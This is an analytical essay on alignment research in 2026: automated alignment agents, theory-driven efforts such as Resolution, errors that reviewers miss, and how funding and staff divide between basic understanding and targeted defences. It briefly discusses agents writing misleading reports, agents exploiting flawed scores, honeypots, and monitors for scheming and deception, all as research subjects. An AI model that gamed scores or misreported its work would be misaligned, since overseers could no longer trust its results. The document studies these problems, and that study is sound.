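In its 2026 work on automated alignment researchers, Anthropic gave agents an alignment problem. People may one day have to supervise AI systems more capable than themselves. Experimenters imitate this by training a strong model on a weak model's answers and measuring how much of the strong model's ability the training brings out. Suppose the weak model scores 60 on a test, and the strong model would score 80 if it learned from correct answers. If the strong model scores 75 after learning from the weak model, it has recovered 15 of the 20 points, or 75% of the gap.

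Anthropic set several agents to work in parallel on raising this percentage. In their survey of such tests, Kirgis and colleagues report that the agents did better than a limited human baseline. Machines can therefore outdo people on some alignment research problems, at least under restricted conditions. But people invented both the problem and the score. People also have to decide what a result on two of today's models implies for supervising a much more capable system, and no experiment on today's models can score that judgment.

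The auditing agents that played the hidden-goal game had the same advantage, because researchers had planted the answer.

Mathematics shows how far AI systems can get when others can check the answer. In 2026, AI disproved a well-known conjecture by Paul Erdős about how often the same distance can occur between points in a plane. In October, OpenAI released a large set of mathematical results from an internal model, with formal versions of many of the proofs, which spell out each step so that a computer program can check it. The next day, OpenAI withdrew three of the manuscripts because of a sign error and revised fourteen others. Even in mathematics, checking took work after publication, but it quickly exposed the mistake, and nobody was harmed in the meantime.

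### Resolution's bet on theory

Resolution, the organisation whose ambitions Ngo praised, wants to bring some of this ease of checking to alignment. Researchers from AISI's alignment team and Timaeus, which applies a mathematical theory of learning to alignment, founded it in 2026 under the name Sequent. Geoffrey Irving, AISI's chief scientist, leads it. Another founder, Daniel Murfet, gave up a tenured post in pure mathematics to direct research at Timaeus. Resolution hopes to have 40 to 80 staff within two years.

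The philanthropic funder Coefficient Giving has awarded Resolution $160 million. The base grant is $108 million, and the other $52 million depends on how hiring goes and how much computing power the work needs. Resolution plans to spend the money on researchers' salaries, small and medium-sized experiments, and large amounts of AI use.

Resolution's founders regard most safety methods at AI companies as reactive, and think they work but give little insight into when they will fail. Resolution wants principled reasons to expect that a model which behaves well in training and tests will also behave well where people cannot easily control it. These reasons might come from a better science of deep learning or from an asymptotic guarantee, which is a theorem that a training method reduces the chance of unsafe behaviour to a tolerable level if training continues for long enough on enough data.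 Resolution plans to prove such theorems under simplifying assumptions, since it does not expect to prove them for neural networks. It would then bring real training as close to those assumptions as possible.

The founders do not think any one line of research is very likely to succeed, so they plan to pursue several that could fill each other's gaps. In debate, for example, two AI systems argue over a question to help a person judge the answer. Game theory may show that the best strategies in a debate are safe, but this helps only if training finds those strategies, and learning theory might show whether it would.

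Theory matters for automation because it gives researchers another way to screen out false progress. Agents can produce far more ideas than people can check. If an idea must be supported by both an experiment and a mathematical argument, fewer bad ideas should get through, so people can let more agents work at once. Resolution also argues that theoretical research has more sources of ground truth than work aimed only at raising a measured score.

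An invented example shows how much the extra filter could help. Suppose 10 of 100 ideas are sound, and an experiment passes 90% of the sound ones and 20% of the rest. Then 9 sound ideas and 18 unsound ones survive, so a third of the survivors are sound. If a theoretical check has the same error rates and its mistakes are independent of the experiment's, about 8 sound ideas and 4 unsound ones remain, which raises the sound share to 69%. But both tests might rest on the same mistaken assumption. If the theoretical check therefore passes 80% of the unsound ideas that got through the experiment, the sound share is only 36%, little better than with the experiment alone.

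Resolution acknowledges that its proofs will concern toy versions of the problem, so even a formal proof will need experiments to back it up. It also acknowledges that models lack the best researchers' sense of which theorems are worth proving, and that choosing good definitions may be the hardest part of mathematics. Resolution therefore wants to gather experienced people, use their judgement to guide the agents, and record that judgement so that models can learn from it.

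A larger doubt is whether automation will work in time, even if the AI systems doing the research have no hidden aims. The founders are not confident that it will. They think superintelligence could arrive within a few years, and they acknowledge that no non-profit working on alignment theory has yet changed how companies train their largest models. If automation does work, Ngo's worry about helping automated capabilities research becomes more serious.

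### Errors that reviewers miss

Irving and Jacob Pfau, who also helped found Resolution, had already co-written a detailed criticism of automated alignment research, *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026). The paper considers a plan in which each generation of AI agents helps to show that the next is safe. It argues that this plan could lead people to confidently release a dangerous system, even if the agents are not trying to sabotage the work.

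The argument depends on the distinction between crisp and fuzzy tasks. A crisp task, such as proving a theorem, has an answer that experts can verify. A fuzzy task has no clear standard of success, though some are still easy to judge, such as recognising a bus in a picture. The dangerous fuzzy tasks are those that people systematically misjudge. Bowkis and colleagues think alignment has many such tasks because researchers cannot safely put a powerful system in a position to do serious harm and see what it does. Researchers have to use proxies, such as tests of honesty, and judge how much the results mean.

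Training agents to satisfy human reviewers will tend to leave the errors that reviewers don't notice. Agents also make mistakes that a human researcher would be unlikely to make. For example, an agent might name a file "scheming_test.py" and so reveal to the model under examination that it is being tested.

Correct research can mislead too. Ten papers might each offer evidence that a model is safe while all relying on one theory of how models behave, and anyone who treated them as independent evidence would be far too confident. Agents with the same training are especially likely to share assumptions, and they can write papers faster than people can work out how the papers are connected. Physicists eventually abandoned the aether, the substance they thought carried light, because experiments repeatedly contradicted it. In alignment, a mistake could go undiscovered until a dangerous system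 is released.

This criticism applies to automated theory as well as automated experiments. A computer can confirm that a theorem follows from its assumptions, but people must still judge whether those assumptions describe a real network closely enough.

Epoch AI's test supports part of the argument, because the agents wrote misleading reports that people had to check closely. But people caught those errors, and the AI reviewers in Kirgis and colleagues' study noticed many of the right problems. Nobody has shown that AI-written alignment research contains more undetected errors than human research. Bowkis and colleagues suggest ways to find out. Agents could work on problems that human researchers have solved since the agents' training ended, so the answers are known. Or one team could have an agent hide errors in a collection of papers while another team tries to find them.

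### What people should do now

The agents in these tests were good at engineering and poor at deciding what was worth doing. General and targeted work each include both kinds of task, so the results do not clearly support leaving targeted work that has a clear score to machines while people concentrate on concepts, though that division seems natural.

| | The answer has a clear score | The answer needs judgement |
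|---|---|---|
| **General understanding** | Proving a theorem; predicting the result of an experiment | Choosing definitions; deciding whether a theorem's assumptions fit real networks |
| **Targeted mitigation** | Blocking known jailbreaks; finding a planted behaviour | Writing a threat model; deciding whether a honeypot resembles a real temptation |

If AI agents do all the targeted work, they will have to make some of the judgements they are worst at, such as which dangers to look for. They are good at proofs, so reserving all conceptual work for people would waste that skill.

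The best division of human effort also depends on whether machines do targeted work themselves or make people more efficient at it. In the worked model, if named threats make up 80% of the risk, the field should spend 0.69 of its one unit of effort on targeted defences. If machines add 0.4 units of targeted work without human effort, people need to supply only 0.29 and can spend the rest of their time on general understanding. If machines instead double the efficiency of human effort against named threats, raising a from 3 to 6, the best targeted share falls only to 0.50. When named threats make up half the risk, the same doubling raises the best share slightly, from 0.23 to 0.27. Today's agents are closer to this second case, because people still choose their tasks and check their work. A near deadline is another reason not to wait for machines to build the defences.

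The other inference is that people should build scorable tasks now, because AI agents will need them. Anthropic's agents could work on weak supervision only because people had already found a way to measure progress on it, and *AuditBench* let an agent run thousands of investigations because researchers had first planted the behaviours. Such tasks can be reused on later models. If agents acquire good judgement, human conceptual work could lose much of its advantage, but scorable tasks may remain useful because people will still need evidence that the judgement is good.

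Agents will exploit a flawed score, and a high result may persuade people that they have solved a problem when they have not. This could have happened with Anthropic's near-copies of its honeypots.

On present evidence, a researcher who can do either kind of work would do better to build scorable tasks, as long as someone can establish the answers without relying on the score. Tasks based on hidden errors or recently solved problems meet that condition, but most honeypots do not, because nobody knows how the model would behave if the temptation were real. What makes a model behave differently in a test is a question for research on general understanding, and people would need at least part of the answer before they could safely let agents optimise honeypot results.

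## How the field divides its money and staff, and what experts say it should fund

Several groups have tried to count alignment researchers or the money that funds them. Most of these groups sort the work by subject or method, so anyone who wants to know how much goes to general understanding and how much to targeted mitigation has to sort it again. Only part of the field has been described in enough detail to do that.

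### Counting staff

Arb Research's *Shallow Review of Technical AI Safety, 2025* gives the broadest count. It covers a year of alignment papers and posts, but the group spent only about two hours on each line of research. The review relied on public information and left out policy, most work on misuse, and general tests of what models can do.

The review estimates that safety teams make up less than 5% of staff at each of five large AI companies, and less than 1% at one of them. It also estimates that more than 500 people "in some sense" work on what it calls iterative alignment, in which post-training teams nudge models towards better outputs. Between 10 and 50 people work on unlearning, the attempt to remove particular knowledge or habits from a trained model, such as dangerous knowledge of virology.

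The phrase "in some sense" matters because post-training teams also make models into better products. Suppose, for illustration, that 200 people work on general understanding and 200 on targeted defences. Understanding then has half the field's staff, but only 22% if the 500 people in post-training also count. Most of those 500 do neither kind of work. For example, a team that trains a model to be more honest may reduce several risks at once without explaining any of them. People who agree on every number could therefore still disagree about whether the field neglects basic research.

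The review's labels don't cleanly separate general understanding from targeted defences. It distinguishes black-box work, which deals with a model's behaviour, from white-box work, which examines its internal activity. It also labels most lines of research by approach (engineering, behavioural or cognitive) and by how badly the researchers assume things might go. "Cognitive" is the closest to general understanding, but the review also uses it for work on monitoring models for deception. Research on emergent misalignment is labelled "behavioural", though much of it tries to explain a strange result.

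*AI safety field growth analysis 2025* counts organisations and their full-time staff, but one of its three largest categories, miscellaneous technical research, combines work as different as resistance to jailbreaks and methods for supervising systems more capable than their supervisors. The other two are language-model safety and interpretability.

### Sorting the interpretability papers again

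The review's web page *White-box safety (i.e. Interpretability)* divides 202 papers among 14 lines of research and briefly describes the aim of each line. That is enough detail for a recount, and the table sorts the lines by aim.

| Aim | Lines of research, with number of papers | Total |
|---|---|---|
| General understanding | Sparse coding (44), reverse engineering (33), learning dynamics (14), structure of representations (13), comparing models before and after further training (9), links with human learning (6), causal abstractions (3) | 122 |
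| Targeted mitigation | Lie and deception detectors (11) | 11 |
| Could be either | Other interpretability (19), activation engineering (15), data attribution (12), monitoring concepts (11), extracting latent knowledge (9), pragmatic interpretability (3) | 69 |

By this count, general understanding makes up 60% of the papers, or 95% if every doubtful case is included. Only the lie detectors are clearly a defence against one failure described in advance.

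These cases are doubtful for different reasons. Activation engineering includes steering vectors, which one researcher might use to test a theory and another to make a model behave better. Data attribution traces a model's behaviour to the training examples that caused it, and that behaviour could be misalignment, bias or a factual error. Research on extracting latent knowledge tries to find out what a model believes even when its answers are false. This would help against deception, but it requires an account of what it means for a model to believe something. Pragmatic interpretability always addresses a concrete safety problem, but the problem varies by project.

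Some papers in the first row are mixed too. OpenAI's researchers used an SAE to compare GPT-4o before and after harmful training, but they did so to explain one particular failure. A paper reporting that SAEs work badly might also count as sparse coding, so the 44 papers on the subject may not all report that it works well.

We would expect general understanding to dominate interpretability, so the recount is weak evidence about the rest of the field. Nanda's team suspects that curiosity-driven work is over-represented relative to its value, but the recount cannot confirm this because it measures only how much of that work there is.

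### Projects for newcomers

Fellowships that train new researchers give some idea of what the field will work on next. In December 2026, Garg's *AI safety research landscape through the lens of fellowships* collected projects and mentors' research streams from the public lists of four fellowships (MATS, SPAR, Pivotal and AI Safety Camp) and tagged each by theme. Garg treats a fellowship project as a bet because the mentor who offers it is committing time to it, whereas a published agenda can list dozens of ideas that nobody pursues.

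A project's tags are a poor guide to its aims, however. One of the 137 projects on SPAR's list for spring 2026 is tagged alignment, AI control and mechanistic interpretability. The project's leaders, Dawn Song and Yiyou Sun at Berkeley, want to find patterns in a model's internal activity that accompany deception and power-seeking, then build a "neural circuit breaker" that stops the model before it acts. They took these behaviours from Anthropic's research on agents that misbehave, so the project is targeted mitigation, but a count of tags would add it to the total for interpretability. The same list includes a project on screening orders for synthetic DNA, which is not alignment research.

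Mentors also need projects that newcomers can finish during a short fellowship. This probably leaves out a lot of slow theoretical work, even if the mentors think it is valuable.

### A few large grants

When the field's effort is measured in money instead of projects, one funder can change the balance between theory and practical defences with a single grant. According to *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs* (Stan, 2026), Redwood Research, a non-profit known for its work on AI control, runs on a $36 million grant from Coefficient Giving. That is about as much as the whole first round of AISI's Alignment Project, which funded 60 projects, and less than a quarter of Coefficient Giving's $160 million award to Resolution.

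Nobody has a reliable total for the field's money and staff. 80,000 Hours' *Grantmaking for AI safety* says it is hard to know how much philanthropic money has gone into the field, and argues that too few people are available to evaluate grants. *AI Safety Ecosystem Research notes* describes an attempt made for MATS in spring 2026, just before a large increase in funding, to estimate the staff and spending of every AI safety organisation. Staff and money may also be divided differently at any given time. *A genealogy of AI safety*, a history of 18 research directions since 2005, found that money and researchers' attention rarely moved together, and that one tended to follow the other by years.

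Much of the money also depends on how well AI companies do. Stan puts the next wave of funding at $40 billion a year and reports that it depends on two stock market listings. Chen (2026) mentions in *Open questions in AI safety grantmaking* that Anthropic has since gone public. Chen asks how likely the leading companies are to lose something like 80% of their value or revenue within two years, and suspects that several major safety donors have much of their wealth in AI. One commenter passed on Claude's estimate of 10% but would have guessed higher.

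Another suggested that a crash might not matter much, because safety funding would be worth less in a world where AI had slowed down. That may be true of urgent defences, but a slowdown would give general research more time to finish, so a crash could cut its funding just as its prospects improved. A funder who values general research for that reason could commit the money several years ahead or hold less of it in AI shares.

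### The Alignment Project

UK AISI launched the Alignment Project in July 2025 with support from governments, companies and philanthropists. UK AISI's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research* reports that the project received more than 800 applications from 466 institutions in 42 countries. AISI judged them on relevance, feasibility, innovation, actionability and team ability, and shortlisted 101. It then helped those applicants sharpen their budgets, plans and theories of change, though Ngo would presumably dislike the request for a theory of change. Expert reviewers and a moderation board then assessed the full proposals.

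The 60 successful projects share £27 million, in grants of £50,000 to £1 million. UK AISI's *Our priority research areas* calls all the work the fund is meant to support "mitigations", but organises the areas by academic discipline, roughly from most theoretical to most empirical. Its two goals are to stop AI systems from carrying out dangerous actions even when they try, and to design systems that do not try. Both goals are too broad to count as threat models, so it would be misleading to call the whole fund targeted mitigation.

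AISI describes three of the projects in some detail:

- Eva Silverstein and Surya Ganguli at Stanford are studying optimisers, the procedures that adjust a network during training. It is hard to predict which of many possible solutions an ordinary optimiser will reach. Theirs should follow a known probability distribution, and they will test whether this lets them steer training away from simple, misaligned solutions.
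- LawZero, a non-profit founded by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, is building a system in which one component proposes hypotheses and another checks them. It trains the checker to have as little agency as possible, to reduce the risk of deception or hidden aims.
- The economists Dirk Bergemann and Stephen Morris are modelling how an AI system adapts to its user's preferences over time, and how its designers could influence its behaviour by choosing what it remembers and forgets.

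The Stanford project pursues general understanding with a practical use in mind. LawZero's project is a broad safeguard that might work without explaining much about how other AI systems behave. The economists' project is harder to classify because they are developing a general theory but want it to produce practical rules for governing AI. None of the three defends against a single named failure. But AISI chose them to show the range of its portfolio, so they can't be treated as representative of the other 57.

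According to UK AISI's *The Alignment Project Research Agenda*, the fund also deliberately concentrates on areas the AI safety community "currently underrates". This is a judgement about where additional money should go, so AISI could believe it and still think that most alignment researchers should work on something more practical.

OpenAI contributed £5.6 million, about a fifth of the money, and had no influence over which projects won. Its *Advancing independent research on AI alignment* argues that progress towards AGI may depend on breakthroughs that change the alignment problem. The company therefore wants to fund work that would still be valuable if the leading methods fail to keep up with more capable systems. It thinks outsiders should do "foundational, conceptual, and uncorrelated work", while companies concentrate on research that needs a lot of computing power and access to the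 latest models.

This reasoning fits Arrow's account of research that companies underfund, and companies rarely make the case so openly. But the argument is for a $7.5 million grant, and it shows little about how OpenAI divides its own safety staff.

The fund may not last long enough for the research it favours. AISI first promised another round in summer 2026, but UK AISI's *The Alignment Project* later described a similar programme that year as unlikely. The institute still expected to run other academic grants. An economist or physicist who has moved into alignment may need more than one grant to produce anything useful, and might return to their old field without a second one.

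### What expert panels recommend

*The Singapore Consensus* (Tegmark, Mindermann and colleagues, 2025) describes how more than 100 people from 11 countries met in Singapore in April 2025 to agree on priorities for technical AI safety research. A committee of eight academics wrote a draft based on the International AI Safety Report and existing lists of priorities, including those of AISI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI. Participants commented in writing and in person, and the organisers revised the draft several times.

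The final document has three parts: assessing risks, developing trustworthy systems, and controlling systems after release. General understanding and targeted mitigation can appear in any of them. Better ways of measuring risk, for example, could help with a named threat or an unfamiliar one. Some work could also fit in more than one part, such as a filter that blocks questions about biological weapons, whose place depends on whether it counts as part of the AI system.

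The participants included company researchers, academics, government officials and staff of non-profits, so their agreement is good evidence that the subjects are worth taking seriously. The method was much less suited to setting a budget, because the organisers were looking for broad consensus, and people agree more easily that a subject deserves attention than on which others should lose funding to support it. They also started from existing lists, which favours subjects that researchers had already named.

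An AI security exercise in July 2026, reported in *AI Security Priorities* (Gekker, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), produced two top-ten lists, one for importance and one for cost-effectiveness. It drew on more than 20 experts from industry, government and civil society, using structured interviews followed by a workshop.

A national strategy to deter other countries from stealing or sabotaging AI systems ranked first for importance. A shared hub of security tools and guidance ranked first for cost-effectiveness but outside the top ten for importance. Something of modest importance can be the best use of a little extra money, just as the value of adding one more researcher can differ from the value of the average researcher. Sharing information about threats and incidents ranked second for importance and sixth for cost-effectiveness.

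None of the top ten priorities is research into how models learn or generalise. Most are policies, institutions or defences against known dangers, such as tamper-proof hardware to protect a model's parameters from theft. This is unsurprising, because the question was about security and many of the respondents work in security. Learning theorists would probably have produced a very different list.

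Commercial interests may have influenced the list too. Three of the authors work for Irregular, a company that tests the security of AI systems, and two of them own shares in it. Irregular's researchers helped to design the interviews and the workshop. Standards for security testing, which could expand the company's market, came second for cost-effectiveness. Gekker and colleagues disclose all this, and RAND, where several of them work, asked independent reviewers to check the method and recommendations for bias. These ties are a reason to treat the ranking of testing standards cautiously, though the proposal may still be good.

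Neither exercise asked people to divide a fixed sum between general understanding and targeted mitigation. A survey that did would need to give everyone the same definitions and tell them to assume the same arrival date for dangerous AI. Otherwise, much of the disagreement would be about the date. It would also need to report the answers by occupation, to show how many respondents recommended their own kind of work.

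### Who is in a position to do what

Only the companies can try a new training method on their most capable models before release, and they see failures first. They are therefore best placed to do work such as Anthropic's audit of Claude Sonnet 4.5, whether the aim is a quick fix or an explanation. However, a release date can cut an investigation short once a model passes its tests.

Academics usually have more time and a wider range of expertise, but less computing power and worse access to models. Funders can partly make up for this. The Alignment Project offers cloud computing and an expert to discuss ideas with, and companies can release models whose parameters anyone can download and retrain. Thinking Machines Lab's *Announcing Safety Research Grants* (2026) offers up to $50,000 in credits for safety research on such models. It suggests research on targeted defences, such as safeguards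 that survive an attempt to train them away, and on when narrow training changes a model's behaviour more broadly, as in emergent misalignment.

Other industry money goes more directly to research on named threats. Frontier Model Forum's *Announcement of New AI Safety Fund Grantees* describes awards of more than $5 million to 11 groups, after calls for proposals on biosecurity, cybersecurity, the evaluation of AI agents, and synthetic content. Apollo Research, for instance, received a grant to build monitors for scheming by AI agents. Outside groups with the right access can do this kind of work as well as companies can, so leaving all targeted research to companies would be a mistake.

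Non-profits can investigate a company without answering to its managers, as Redwood did after a security breach involving OpenAI's agents, but they depend on a few donors. Governments can pay for research that benefits everyone and have some powers that no other funder has. The security experts wanted governments to share classified intelligence about threats with AI companies and to invest in protections that no single company could justify commercially. AISI combines several of these roles. It has more than 100 technical staff and priority access to leading models, and it gives grants to outside researchers.

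### Whether companies are making too few bets

The companies that do the most safety work study a wide range of subjects. The *Shallow Review* lists thirteen safety teams at Anthropic, working on everything from interpretability to the welfare of models, and seven at Google DeepMind. This does not support the worry, which is part of the case for outside research, that safety work inside companies has narrowed to too few approaches. The range is smaller elsewhere. The review describes xAI's safety teams as nominally focused on misuse, and Meta's safety work as part of its capabilities research. A single year's list also can't show that the range has narrowed, which would require comparable figures from earlier years.

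The worry is more convincing when it concerns shared assumptions. According to the review, iterative alignment depends on many of them, including that AI will improve fairly smoothly, that models will not suddenly become good at deception, and that they will think in roughly human concepts. If one of these is false, many teams could all fail even though they study different subjects.

A calculation with invented numbers shows how much this could matter. Suppose ten teams each have an independent 20% chance of solving an important problem, but only if future systems resemble today's, and the probability of that is 70%. The chance that at least one team succeeds is about 62%. Adding ten more such teams would raise it to 69%. Adding one team instead, with a 20% chance of success whether or not future systems resemble today's, would raise it to 70%. Even with only a 5% chance of success, that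 team would add slightly more than an eleventh team of the original kind.

The calculation supports OpenAI's wish for uncorrelated research, but foundational research is not always uncorrelated. Interpretability researchers mostly study today's networks, so they share an important assumption with the post-training teams. Cutting off an AI agent's internet access, by contrast, is a targeted defence that needs no theory of how the agent thinks. A funder who wants projects with independent risks would have to ask each applicant what would make the project fail and compare the answers across the portfolio.
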